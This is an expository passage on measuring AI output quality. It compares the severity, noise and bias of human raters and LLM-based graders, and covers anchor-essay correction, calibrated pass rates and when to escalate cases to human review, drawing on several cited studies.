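The Arena votes don't show whether a voter has become more demanding or better at noticing faults. If a voter used to overlook invented sources and now checks for them, the later verdicts are harsher but also more accurate. The voter would withdraw the old verdicts and keep the new ones, so the old ones count as errors under the test used earlier. Holding this voter to the 2023 standard would make the ratings more consistent but less accurate.

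Raters may also need to see several outputs before they know what to look for. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar et al., 2024) calls this criteria drift, because people revise their criteria as they grade. A reviewer may not think to penalise needless warnings until the tenth answer that contains one. The reviewer has then judged the first nine by a different standard from the rest, and needs to grade them again.

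The scientists at Duke showed no clear sign of this. Zhang, Wang and Chen estimated how much each of eight qualities, such as originality and clarity, contributed to the overall scores, and found no significant change between the surveys. But the scientists were given the same eight qualities both times, so they had little opportunity to come up with new ones.

Sometimes users' needs do rise. An answer that saved people an hour in 2023 may be useless to them once every competing product does better. Developers should keep that change in the data if they want to know whether users are satisfied today, but remove it if they want to know whether the model itself has become worse. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend reporting both the current rejection rate and a rate corrected using frozen references.

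A company could test whether raters have become better at noticing faults or just more demanding by mixing saved answers, some with known faults and some without, into their work at intervals. Raters who reject more of the faulty answers but no more of the sound ones have become better at noticing faults. If they reject more of both, they have probably become more demanding.

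## How much an automated grader varies, compared with people

People's verdicts depend heavily on who gives them and when, so a company might prefer to have one program apply one standard to every output. Two premises of the argument support that choice: a fixed automated grader varies less than people do, and it is no more biased. The evidence on variation favours graders, provided they really are fixed, but the evidence on bias is much less favourable.

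### What has to stay fixed

A change to a grader's model, prompt, rubric or settings can change its verdicts. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two OpenAI models compare pairs of answers using two prompts that meant the same thing but were worded differently. The preferred answer changed in 5 of 20 cases. Each preference was the majority verdict from only 20 runs, so chance may explain some of the changes on evenly matched pairs.

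How much a grader's verdicts vary also depends on how the developer orders the answers, because a grader may favour whichever comes first. Always putting the same answer first makes the verdicts more repeatable, but any such bias then affects all of them in the same direction. Shuffling the order turns the bias into noise, which largely cancels over many runs.

The temperature setting controls how randomly a model chooses its words. At temperature 0 the model should always choose the most likely word, but a grader's verdicts can still change, probably because the vendor's computers group requests differently and make slightly different rounding errors each time. Sometimes the user can't change the setting. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) ran most of its graders at temperature 0, but GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, accepts only temperature 1.

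The model itself is the hardest part to hold constant. Companies usually rent models over the internet, and the same name may refer to a different version next month. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, an audit of twelve graders, Sunkavalli (2026) checked for such changes by sending every grader the same twelve essays at the start, middle and end of the study. One grader, Claude Sonnet 4, became unavailable partway through because the provider had restricted access to the old version. A company can avoid both problems by running an openly available model on its own computers.

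### Which comparison is fair

Two people may disagree because they differ in severity, taste or tiredness. When an automated grader disagrees with itself on a second run, the only possible source is the equivalent of occasion noise, which is the variation in one person's judgments of the same item at different times. Comparing disagreement between people with a grader's disagreement with itself therefore makes automated graders look more consistent than they are. A fair test compares repeat ratings by one person with repeat runs of one grader, or disagreement between randomly chosen people with disagreement between randomly chosen graders.

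Still, a company deciding between twenty reviewers and one grader has some reason to make the lopsided comparison. It would send each case to whichever reviewer was free, so differences between reviewers would add noise to its verdicts, but differences between graders would not, because the same grader would judge every case.

But those differences don't disappear. Suppose that reviewers' severities have a standard deviation of one point around the right standard, that graders' severities do too, and that nothing else varies. If a random reviewer judges each case, the mean squared error is 1, and all of it is noise. If the company instead picks one grader at random for every case, the expected squared error is still 1, but all of it is bias, an error of unknown size that affects every case. This is fairer to the people whose cases are judged, and one correction could fix all the verdicts.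 But errors that would have cancelled in an average over many reviewers no longer do.

### An early comparison

*AlpacaEval*, a benchmark that ranks chatbots by having a language model compare their answers, includes a table comparing automated graders with people. For each of about 650 requests, four crowdworkers chose the better of two answers. The developers then ran various graders on the same pairs, typically four times each, with the answers in random order. The models are now old, but the table shows how much the comparison depends on the definition of noise. It doesn't prove that graders are less noisy than people, though it could easily be read that way.

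| Who chooses | Agreement with people | "Bias" | "Variance" | Picks a clearly longer answer | Price per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with *AlpacaEval*'s prompt | 69.2% | 28.4 | 14.6 | 68% | $13.60 |
| Llama 3 70B | 67.5% | 32.3 | 8.2 | 79% | $0.40 |
| One person | 65.7% | 0 | 34.3 | 64% | $300 |
| Claude | 65.3% | 32.4 | 18.5 | 66% | $3.30 |
| A rule that always picks the longer answer | 62.2% | 37.8 | 0 | 100% | $0 |
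| ChatGPT | 57.3% | 39.4 | 34.1 | 59% | $0.80 |

"Variance" is the percentage of cases in which one of a grader's four verdicts differs from the majority of the other three. "Bias" is the percentage of pairs on which the grader's majority verdict differs from the people's. Neither is the usual statistical quantity. A grader that wrongly favoured the long answer on 14% of pairs and the short answer on another 14% would have no statistical bias towards either length, because the errors cancel, but its "bias" by this definition would be 28%.

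The two figures also don't add up to the total error, because when a grader's usual verdict is wrong, departing from it corrects the error. For GPT-4 the figures sum to 43.0, but its single verdicts disagree with the human majority only 30.8% of the time.

*AlpacaEval* gives people a bias of 0 because it uses their majority as the standard, so they would still score 0 if all of them were biased towards long answers. A rule that always picks the longer answer has no variance and agrees with people nearly as often as one person does (62.2% against 65.7%), although it ignores the answers' content. Longer answers may usually have been better in this sample, or the crowdworkers may have shared a bias towards length. *AlpacaEval*'s documentation leans towards a shared bias and warns that crowdworkers often favour style over factual accuracy.

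The graders' "bias" figures are probably too high, as the documentation acknowledges, because four people are a small panel. If each person independently picked the more popular answer 74% of the time, agreement would be roughly the observed 65.7%. A panel of four, with ties settled at random, would then side with the less popular answer on 17% of pairs, so even a grader that always chose the more popular answer would have a "bias" of 17.

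The 34.3 for people mixes two kinds of noise. The four verdicts came from four different people, so the figure includes both their lasting differences in taste and each person's inconsistency from one occasion to the next. The 14.6 for GPT-4 came from rerunning a single grader. And even in this lopsided comparison ChatGPT varied as much as people did, so a grader isn't steadier merely because it is a program. (Low variance isn't always the aim, either, since variance can help when a grader stands in for human feedback, as the earlier AlpacaFarm project found.)

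### The same grader twice

Yagubyan ran GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini as graders 50 times each on 29 pairs of answers at temperature 1. On average, 13.6% of a grader's runs differed from its most common verdict on that pair. The medians for the two graders were much lower, at 4% and 6%, but more than a quarter of the pairs exceeded 20% and one reached 56%. Rates above 50% were possible because graders could also declare a tie. The unstable pairs were mostly about coding, writing and reasoning.

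The chance that a second run contradicts the first is higher than these percentages suggest, because either run may be the unusual one. Two runs would disagree on roughly a fifth of the 29 pairs. The ten people who repeated their comparisons after three days contradicted themselves on 32%. This suggests the automated graders were steadier, even though Yagubyan chose pairs of similar quality and shuffled their order, both of which make a grader less stable. But the people judged different pairs, so this is only a rough comparison.

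At temperature 0, the share of runs that differed from the usual verdict fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. GPT-4o-mini also favoured answer A on 21 of the 29 questions. Yagubyan treats this as a preference for the first answer, but concedes that it may partly be self-preference, because GPT-4o-mini wrote the A answers. Rerunning the grader would not remove either tendency.

Newer graders are also fairly consistent when they judge the same item again. In a spot check by Rao and Callison-Burch, Luna gave the same verdict twice on 71 of 82 items (87%). They also tested two "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted verdict and write no text. Perplexity's Decider gave identical verdicts on every repeated item, though the two runs were only minutes apart. TypeSafe's Jev changed about 3% of its verdicts at least once over five passes through a set of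 chemistry answers.

A grader can be very repeatable and still measure badly. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small models score 300 answers from 0 to 100, three times each. Llama 3 8B gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of answers, and Qwen 2.5 7B did so for 92.3%. But the correlation with the average score from nine people was only 0.275 for Llama and 0.340 for Qwen. Llama, the more repeatable model, also scored answers an average of 23 points higher than people did, compared with 10 points for Qwen.

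These graders are weak, and the answers came from GPT-2, which is very weak by current standards. The nine people also agreed unusually well, with an average pairwise correlation of 0.967. That is far above the agreement in any of the preference datasets, so the gap between graders and people may be smaller on ordinary tasks.

### Twelve graders and 2,377 essays

Sunkavalli's audit, a single-author preprint from August 2026, partly allows both fair comparisons. Twelve models from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Qwen scored 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school exam, three times each. Each of five criteria is worth up to 200 points, for a maximum of 1,000. Eleven of the models also scored 1,400 English school essays, each already scored by two trained human raters. Sunkavalli set the hypotheses and analysis rules before collecting the data, although nobody outside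 the project confirmed the date.

The Portuguese scores divide up as follows.

| Source of variance | Share | Equivalent in human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between essays and between their topics | 60.2% | Not noise |
| Choice of grader | 16.7% | Level noise |
| Graders' different responses to particular essays and topics | 15.3% | Pattern noise |
| Repetition by the same grader | 7.8% | Occasion noise |

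If a company reruns one grader on an essay, the scores have a standard deviation of about 43 points. If it also picks the grader at random each time, the standard deviation rises to about 98 points. Most of the noise in automated grading therefore comes from the choice of grader, which can't be detected by rerunning the same one.

Scoring the same essay repeatedly adds little noise to an automated grader's scores, even by human standards. For nine of the twelve graders, differences between essays accounted for at least 80% of the variance in single scores. The figure was 59% for the Duke scientists, who rated the same research idea twice. However, the scientists' ratings were weeks apart, and the essays were chosen to cover a wide range of quality, which makes any grader look more reliable. Sunkavalli ran the graders at temperature 0.7, and that setting alone produced between 38% and 100%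 of the variation between repetitions.

The graders differed widely in severity. On average, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B scored the essays 30 points above the human reference and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored them 189 points below it, a gap of 219 points. That averages more than one 40-point step on each of the five criteria. Yet all twelve graders' scores had correlations between 0.47 and 0.56 with the human scores. Subtracting 200 points from every score doesn't change a correlation, so developers who choose graders by correlation won't notice how harsh they are.

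Across the four sets of English essays, the two trained human raters' average scores differed by 0.7% to 1.0% of the scale, while those of the most lenient and harshest automated graders differed by 15% to 33%. Comparing the extremes of eleven graders with the gap between two people is hardly fair, so Sunkavalli also estimated standard deviations. By this measure, the automated graders' severity varied 8 to 15 times as much as the human raters'.

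That ratio probably exaggerates the difference between automated graders and people in general. Each human figure rests on a single pair of raters, and if several people shared each role, differences in their severity would have partly averaged out. The raters had also been trained, while the graders received only written criteria. The largest gap between two graders was about 1.2 standard deviations of the human scores, and a typical gap was about half a standard deviation. The two reviewers at the recruiting firm micro1 differed by 0.79 standard deviations. So graders vary far more than a well-trained examination panel, but perhaps no more than an ordinary team of reviewers.

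A grader's severity can also change with the wording of the rubric and the way scores are requested. When Sunkavalli reworded the rubrics, the order of the graders from harshest to most lenient changed considerably for the English rubric but stayed nearly the same for the Portuguese one. Asking for one overall score instead of five separate ones shifted some graders' severity by as much as 0.79 standard deviations. A company therefore can't assume that a severity correction measured on one task will work on another.

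An automated grader's severity can also vary with the quality of the essay. On the Portuguese essays, graders scored the weakest fifth 62 points above the human reference and the strongest fifth 216 points below it. Some of this difference would probably appear even if the graders were unbiased, because the essays with the lowest human scores include some that the human rater happened to underrate. To avoid this problem, Sunkavalli sorted the English essays by one human's score and compared the graders with the other human. The graders still compressed the scale in two of the four sets, but they did not in the third, and they stretched it in the fourth.

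The audit also covered halo, the tendency for one overall impression to influence the scores on separate criteria. In the planned comparison, automated graders appeared to show at least as much halo as trained raters, but the two groups had scored different essays on different criteria. When Sunkavalli had the graders score the same traits of the same essays as two human raters, no grader showed more halo than the more affected rater. Sending a separate request for each criterion cut the graders' halo roughly in half.

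### A conflicting result on severity

Song and colleagues had two people and seven language models score the same 120 pieces of Chinese writing, and their results seem to contradict the audit. On overall scores, severity varied more between the two people than among the models. The variance in severity on stories was 0.091 for the people and 0.036 for the models. On email replies, it was 0.096 for the people and zero for the models.

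Looking at individual tasks resolves most of the conflict. A model that was harsh on one writing task was often lenient on the next, so its severity averaged out, while the people were equally harsh on both. Adding the variance from these shifts gives 0.106 for the models and 0.091 for the people on stories, and 0.188 and 0.100 on email replies. On each task, then, the models' severities varied at least as much as the people's. Song and colleagues had also given the models sample essays with scores, which may have brought their severities closer together than those of Sunkavalli's graders. All these figures are uncertain because they come from only two human graders and 30 students.

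The models also ranked the students less consistently than people did. With two randomly chosen raters and two tasks of each type, the reliability of the average score was 0.81 for people and 0.71 for models.

An automated grader usually varies less than people do if its model, prompt and settings stay the same. A company that would otherwise spread its cases over many reviewers will therefore usually get more consistent verdicts by sending them all to one such grader. But two companies that use different graders, or one company that changes its grader during the year, can get verdicts that differ as much as those of two people, and sometimes much more.

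### New versions and anchor essays

Replacing a model with its successor changed the severity of the grader in all five of Sunkavalli's comparisons.

| Old version → new version | Change in average score, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 → 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 → 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 → 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite → Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B → Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

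All five changes were larger than chance would explain, and they followed no pattern. Sonnet became more lenient with one update and much harsher with the next. People's standards also drift, but votes on Chatbot Arena became harsher gradually, over many months. An automated grader can change suddenly. If a school switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two terms, its students would appear to drop 133 points even if they wrote as well as before.

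Agreement with human scores also shifted in four of the five comparisons. Sunkavalli had expected it to stay the same, which would have hidden the change between versions. Having both versions score the same anchor essays is a more direct check. Twenty essays were enough to detect four of the five changes at least 86% of the time, but the 19-point change required about a hundred.

Anchor essays with human scores can also correct a grader's severity. Sunkavalli tested this only after the main results were known, so the evidence is weaker than that from the planned analyses. Without correction, the average grader had a typical error of 191 points on new essays. Subtracting its average offset, as measured on 10, 30 or 100 anchor essays, reduced the error to 167, 162 or 160 points respectively, so most of the improvement came from the first ten essays. In a simulation of the switch from Sonnet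 4.5 to 4.6, fresh anchoring on 100 essays removed almost all of the false 133-point decline, leaving an uncertainty of about 13 points either way.

Correcting for bias helps some graders much more than others, because bias accounts for more of their error. Sonnet 4.6 had a typical error of 243 points and a bias of 189. Since 243² is about 189² + 153², removing the bias would leave an error of about 153 points. Llama 3.3 had a typical error of 183 points but a bias of only 30, so removing it would still leave about 181. After this correction, Sonnet 4.6, the harshest of the twelve graders, would be among the most accurate, and Llama 3.3, the only lenient one, would be the least accurate.

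After the correction, the remaining disagreement is mostly about particular essays. Some of it is error in the human scores, which came from practice-essay websites that don't say who gave them. But it still affects pass/fail decisions. With a pass mark of 600, Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all essays and wrongly passed 1%. After correction with 100 anchor essays, it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%, so it was still wrong about more than a quarter of the essays, and most of its errors were now wrong passes. For a safety check, where passing a bad output is worse than blocking a good one, such a correction would do more harm than good.

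### Comparing the errors of graders and people

*AlpacaEval* has the flaw of using people as both the competitor and the standard. The English essays allow a better test, because one trained rater's scores can be compared with the other's. If graders gained more from low noise than they lost through bias, they should come closer to the human scores than another trained person does. The best grader did so on only one of the four essay sets, with an error of 2.63 points against the person's 2.74. On the other three the person was closer, with errors of 0.63 points against the grader's 0.85, 0.52 against 0.69, and 1.88 against 3.54. Averaging three runs of the grader didn't change this, because averaging removes only the small part of the error that varies from run to run.

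Rao and Callison-Burch found that how well automated graders compare with human raters depends heavily on the task. On essays by learners of English, three language-model graders matched the human score exactly on 14% to 30% of items, compared with 51% for an individual human rater. On answers to long-form questions, they matched it on 65% to 72%, compared with 55% for a human. However, knowing only whether ChatGPT or a Reddit user had written the answer was enough to match 68%, so the graders may not have needed to judge its content. In GDPval, the automated grader agreed with professionals 66% of the time, less often than the professionals agreed with one another.

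A narrow range of scores isn't evidence of accuracy. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (Hamna, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) compared the ratings that Indian data workers and two automated graders gave to chatbots' answers to health questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. The standard deviation of the scores, divided by their mean, was 0.273 for people and 0.066 for the automated graders, which gave almost every answer a score near the maximum. This measure includes real differences between good and bad answers, so it doesn't show that people were four times as noisy.

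The two graders' scores correlated 0.40 with each other but only about 0.13 with people's scores. Noise in the human ratings and the narrow range of the graders' scores would both lower the correlation with people. But the graders may also score answers by similar standards that differ from those of the people who would use the chatbot.

### Errors that graders share

Combining several graders can reduce errors if their mistakes are independent. If three graders are each independently wrong on 20% of cases, their majority vote is wrong on only 10.4%. If they are all wrong on the same cases, the majority vote is still wrong on 20%.

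Rao and Callison-Burch tested how much the errors overlap, using about 5,000 judgements from seven public benchmarks. They took the 84 mistakes Jev was most confident about, twelve from each of seven sets of items. Three language-model graders from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek judged the same items, and 242 of their 252 verdicts (96.0%) repeated Jev's wrong answer. If the errors were independent, the expected rate would be 50.3%, after allowing for how often each grader gives that answer to similar items. The vendors' more expensive models repeated the wrong answer almost as often, 94.8% of the time.

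Where several people had rated the items, they had disagreed with one another on 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors, so the official scores may be debatable and some of these errors may not be mistakes. The sample also contains only the most confident errors. Among all of Jev's errors, the other graders repeated its answer 19 to 34 percentage points more often than expected in six of the seven sets, and 9 points more often in the other. The errors still overlap a great deal, but the 96% figure overstates how much. A panel of graders did not clearly beat the most accurate single grader in any condition.

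Automated graders can also share a tendency to score harshly. On the English essays, all eleven graders scored below the trained raters in all four sets. On the Portuguese essays, the average of Sunkavalli's twelve graders is 88 points below the human reference. Averaging the twelve would remove most of the differences between them but not the 88-point gap. Averaging human raters has the same limitation, because they share errors too.

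### From essays to other AI outputs

Severity matters less in many evaluations of AI outputs than for essays. It largely cancels out when a grader compares two answers, so the 219-point gap is weak evidence of how well graders choose between chatbots. Sunkavalli didn't find clear evidence that correcting for severity changes which grader agrees best with people. Severity matters most when a grader must approve or reject a single output, as in human fallback.

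Other differences make essays an easier case. Examination boards have written official criteria and trained people to apply them, while many AI developers have done neither. Students also write the essays themselves, so essay studies can't show whether a model favours its own answers when grading. However, the audit allowed only very short replies, so the graders couldn't reason in writing before scoring, which might have improved their results.

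A fixed grader therefore doesn't always avoid greater bias. On some tasks, some graders come as close to human scores as another person does, and a modest set of anchor items can remove much of a constant offset. A company has to establish this for its own grader and task, and again after each new version. It would also need human scores for the difficult cases it currently sends to people, because a correction measured on ordinary outputs may be wrong for them. People are likely to disagree most about those cases, so the company would need several human scores for each to know what the grader's score should be.

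## What the extra variation costs

A fixed automated grader usually gives more consistent verdicts than a team of raters. How much harm inconsistent verdicts do, if any, depends on whether people use them to compare systems, decide single cases or train models.

### Comparing two systems

Suppose system X gives the better answer to 55% of requests and system Y to the other 45%. A rater who always recognised the better answer would choose X in 55% of comparisons. A real rater is right only with some probability p, which we can assume to be the same whichever system is better. This rater chooses X when X is better and the rater is right, and also when X is worse and the rater is wrong. If w is the share of requests on which X is really better, then

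observed win rate = wp + (1 − w)(1 − p) = 1/2 + (2p − 1)(w − 1/2)

If the rater is right with probability p, the errors multiply X's lead over 50% by 2p − 1. For a rater who is right 82% of the time, the factor is 0.64, and X wins 53.2% of comparisons instead of 55%. Errors of this kind make the lead harder to distinguish from luck, but on average they don't make the worse system look better.

A lead half as large takes four times as many comparisons to detect, because the number needed grows with the inverse square of the lead. Near an even win rate, rater error therefore multiplies the number by 1/(2p − 1)². By the earlier formula that links accuracy to the agreement rate A, (2p − 1)² equals 2A − 1, so the multiplier is

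1/(2A − 1)

A developer would need about 2.4 times as many comparisons from raters who agree 71% of the time, like the professionals in GDPval, as from perfect raters, and 3.1 times as many from raters who agree 66% of the time, like the crowdworkers in *AlpacaEval*. To have an 80% chance of showing that X's lead is statistically significant, the developer would need about 780 comparisons from perfect raters, 1,870 at 71% agreement, and 2,450 at 66%.

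The burden of the extra comparisons depends on the task. At *AlpacaEval*'s price of $300 per 1,000 human judgements, going from 780 to 1,870 comparisons costs about $330. In GDPval, where a comparison took over an hour, the same increase would take more than a thousand hours of professionals' time. The multiplier is also too low if raters make the same mistakes. With the error correlation of 0.3 from the earlier example, they are right only about 71% of the time, and the multiplier rises to 5.7.

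Noise makes a win rate much harder to measure precisely when the true rate is far from 50%. If X is really better on 90% of requests, raters who agree 71% of the time need 4.8 times as many comparisons as perfect raters to reach the same precision. But a developer who only wants to know which system is better needs about 30 of these noisy comparisons.

More comparisons don't help if the errors favour one system. Suppose raters like long answers and Y writes longer ones. They recognise the better answer 70% of the time when it is X's and 94% of the time when it is Y's. They are right on 81% of all requests, almost as often as before, but X now wins only 41% of comparisons. Collecting more comparisons would make the developer more confident in the wrong conclusion, that Y is better.

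### What more items can't average out

When raters score answers one at a time, differences in severity cause a similar problem. Suppose k raters share n answers equally and each answer gets one score. Leaving aside the luck of which answers are in the sample, the noise in a system's average score is

noise² = level noise²/k + (pattern noise² + occasion noise²)/n

In the invented table of three raters, the squared level, pattern and occasion noise were 0.67, 1 and 0.5. If one randomly chosen rater scores 100 answers, the noise in the average is about 0.83 points. With 10,000 answers it is still 0.82, because the rater's severity shifts every score by the same amount. If ten raters split 100 answers between them, the noise falls to 0.29.

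Rater severity distorts a comparison between two systems when different people score each one, but cancels out when the same raters score both. The distortion can easily arise when a developer compares a new model with last year's results. *EuroExec* (2026), a benchmark in which experts judge how well models handle European executives' decisions, acknowledges that another batch of evaluators would produce different numbers. Adding new models also becomes harder as the organisation loses access to the original experts. A fixed grader can score old and new outputs with the same severity for as long as its version remains available.

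Some pattern noise also remains after averaging over items. If a rater dislikes bullet points and one system uses them in every answer, the rater will mark that system down thousands of times. Asking for comparisons instead of scores doesn't remove this effect. The developer has to add raters or decide whether bullet points should affect the ratings.

### Correcting a grader with human labels

Using a grader on thousands of outputs reduces the cost of comparisons but leaves the grader's own errors in the result. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, describe a way to correct for them. Let θ be the true share of correct answers, q₁ the probability that the grader passes a correct answer, and q₀ the probability that it fails an incorrect one. On average, the grader passes

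raw pass rate = (q₁ + q₀ − 1)θ + (1 − q₀)

With q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.7, a system that is right 40% of the time gets a raw pass rate of 54%, and one that is right 60% of the time gets 66%. A real gap of 20 points becomes 12. If q₁ and q₀ are equal, this is the same shrinkage as for the comparisons above. Turning the equation round gives the correction:

θ = (raw pass rate + q₀ − 1)/(q₁ + q₀ − 1)

For the first system, (0.54 + 0.7 − 1)/0.6 gives back 40%.

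To estimate q₁ and q₀, the developer still needs people to label a calibration set. It may seem simpler to have them judge the system's answers directly and leave out the grader. Lee and colleagues therefore compared two ways to spend the same number of human labels, m. People can judge m answers, which gives an uncertain estimate because m answers are only a sample. Or they can label m answers for calibration, after which the grader judges an almost unlimited number of others, so that nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from q₁ and q₀. If half the answers are correct and q₁ and q₀ both equal q, the variances are:

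- human labels alone: 1/(4m)
- corrected grader: q(1 − q)/(m(2q − 1)²)

The corrected grader has the lower variance if q is above about 85.4%. When q is 90%, 100 human labels used for calibration give the same precision as about 178 used directly. When nearly all answers are correct or nearly all are wrong, human labels alone give a precise estimate, so the grader has to be more accurate to have lower variance. With q at 90%, it does so for true pass rates between 17% and 83%.

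On preference votes from Chatbot Arena, none of the seven graders that Lee and colleagues tested was accurate enough for corrected estimates to be more precise than those from direct human labels, though stronger graders such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. On *AlpacaEval*, even the small GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough. Correction still reduced the average bias in the estimated win rates of all six models they examined on Chatbot Arena, so it can be worth doing even where it is less precise.

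The method treats human labels as the truth, which may partly explain the failure on Chatbot Arena. Raters who agree 71% of the time and make independent errors are each right about 82% of the time. If the voters are that accurate, a perfect grader would match only 82% of their votes. It needs to match 85.4%, so it would fail because of the voters' mistakes.

Noise in the labels can also bias the corrected result. Suppose a perfect grader passes 60% of a system's answers. The people who label the calibration set are right 82% of the time, and the set contains equal numbers of good and bad answers. Both q₁ and q₀ are then estimated at 82%, and the formula changes the true 60% to 66%. Adding more of these labels doesn't remove the error, so cheap, noisy labels are a poor basis for calibration.

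The correction remains valid if the new outputs contain a different share of correct answers from the calibration set, but not if the grader makes different kinds of mistakes on them, for instance because they are longer or more difficult. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes another method that includes the grader's error rates in the estimate and can let them vary between kinds of output. Both methods correct a pass rate but don't show which individual verdicts are wrong, so they don't help a company that has to decide about a particular answer.

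### Deciding a single case

Suppose an automated grader checks 1,000 outputs and a company sends the 150 with the least certain grades to human raters. On these 150, the grader would be wrong 35% of the time and a single rater would be wrong 30% of the time. If three raters make independent errors, their majority is wrong when at least two of them are, and the probability of that is 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³, or about 22%.

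| Who decides the 150 cases | Wrong verdicts | Errors saved | Reviews | Reviews per error saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The grader | 52.5 | – | 0 | – |
| One rater | 45 | 7.5 | 150 | 20 |
| Majority of three raters | 32.4 | 20.1 | 450 | 22 |

In this example, a single human review of each case produces modestly fewer mistakes than a fixed grader, but the outcome then depends on which rater is available. Two raters who each err 30% of the time independently would disagree on 42% of the cases, so a second rater would reverse 63 of the 150 verdicts. If a majority of three raters decided each case, a second panel would still reverse about 51. A fixed grader treats the same output the same way almost every time. Human review is better if the company cares only about the number of wrong verdicts, but the choice is less clear if it must also treat like cases alike.

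These results depend heavily on the raters' 30% error rate on escalated cases. If the company had tested its raters on ordinary outputs and found an 18% error rate, it would expect one rater to prevent 25.5 errors on the escalated cases, more than three times the real number. If raters err 40% of the time on those cases, sending each one to a single rater adds 7.5 errors, and a majority of three does no better than the grader. The company therefore has to measure human error on the cases it escalates, against a more reliable standard such as an expert panel with time to check the facts.

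It also has to check whether its raters err independently. If they err 10% of the time on half of the escalated cases and 50% of the time on the other half, their average error rate is still 30%. But a majority of three is wrong on 26.4% of the cases and prevents 12.9 errors instead of 20.1.

A review pays for itself if

(grader's error rate − rater's error rate) × cost of a wrong verdict > cost of a review

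In the example, the difference is five percentage points, so a review is worthwhile only if it costs less than 5% of what a wrong verdict costs. If reviewers were never wrong, the limit would be 35%. Assuming perfect reviewers would therefore overstate the value of escalation sevenfold.

Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, make that assumption in a study of content moderation. A language model decides whether content breaks a rule, and a simple statistical model then predicts whether that decision is right. The prediction uses the probabilities the language model gave to each possible verdict, its stated confidence, and whether its output flagged missing evidence or an unclear policy. If the predicted chance of being right is too low, a person reviews the case. Bachar and colleagues report a better trade-off between accuracy and cost than with existing measures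 of uncertainty, but they count every error sent to a person as caught.

The assumption matters because they set the cost of a review at about 64% of the cost of a missed error, based on reviewers' pay and the business lost when customers leave. At that price, even a perfect reviewer is worth paying only if the model is more than 64% likely to be wrong. The published cost formula also favours escalation too much. It adds the cost of an error when the system misses one and subtracts the same cost when a reviewer catches one, so catching an error appears to save twice what the error costs.

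### Which cases graders find difficult

The cases that graders are unsure about also tend to divide people. Jung, Brahman and Choi (*Trust or Escalate*, 2024) found this while testing a system that refuses to judge when its confidence is low. For each pair of answers, they showed a language model examples of different people's preferences and had it imitate several of those people. The system treated disagreement among the imitated people as low confidence. Cheap models judged first and passed pairs they were unsure about to stronger ones. If the last model was also unsure, the system gave no verdict.

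To set the confidence thresholds, Jung and colleagues used about 500 pairs with human labels. They started with a very high threshold and lowered it while they could still be 90% sure that the system would agree with people at the target rate. On Chatbot Arena, with a target of 85% agreement, the system judged 63% of the pairs and met the target in 91% of repeated tests. When GPT-4 judged every pair, it agreed with people on only 78%. The models are old, but the method works with any grader. The method leaves the other 37% of pairs for someone else to judge, and the guarantee doesn't cover them.

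They then had three to five people judge each pair, in a test with the target set at 90%. On average, 81.5% of the people sided with the majority on pairs the system had refused to judge, compared with 90.2% on pairs it had judged. The gap is larger than it looks, because even coin tosses would give 69% to 75% on this measure. If three people judged each pair, any two of them agreed 63% of the time on the refused pairs and 80% on the others. If their errors were independent, they erred about 24% of the time on the refused pairs and 11% on the others. A company that measured its raters on ordinary cases could therefore easily underestimate their error rate on cases like the refused ones by half.

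Newer results are mostly similar. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labeled each turn of a conversation, and all five agreed on about a quarter of the items. A grader matched their yes-or-no verdict 80% of the time when three or four of them agreed, and 75.5% of the time when the most popular score had only two votes. Some of this drop is unavoidable, because a score with two votes out of five is a weak standard. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026), language models showed uncertainty on the same dimensions as human annotators. In most of the disagreements between models and people, the model answered "Unknown/Hard to Say" and the person chose a side. However, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 most often disagreed with people by choosing the opposite side. Relying on a strong model's expressed uncertainty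 to find contested cases may therefore miss many of them.

AI graders also fail on cases that people find clear. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a Llama grader and two human coders classified how AI models respond when a user disagrees with them. On most questions, the grader matched the coders in 84% to 96% of the cases where the two coders agreed. But on a four-way question about what happened to the model's original claim, it matched them in only 44.9% of such cases. Chance-corrected agreement on that question was almost the same between grader and human (0.52) as between the two humans (0.54), so the usual statistic did not reveal the problem. Merging the four categories into "kept" and "dropped" raised the match to 85.2%.

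Cases like these are good candidates for escalation, because people can supply an answer that the grader lacks. Escalating an output that splits raters 60 to 40 is less useful, because the company gets one person's vote from a divided group. Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, tries to tell the two situations apart. The grader predicts how a group of people would divide their votes, and a statistical model estimates how far to trust that prediction. Collecting more human labels reduces uncertainty about the true split but does not reduce the disagreement itself.

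Lail first tested this on 500 imaginary three-sided dice, where the true probabilities were known and rolls stood in for people's votes. The grader read a description of each die and predicted the results of 100 rolls. The estimate of the grader's ignorance correlated fairly well with its actual error (rank correlation 0.66) and had almost no relation to how evenly the die's results were spread. The grader's stated confidence was misleading. It averaged 91 out of 100 when the description contained no useful information, and 15 when the description was detailed and the predictions were almost perfect.

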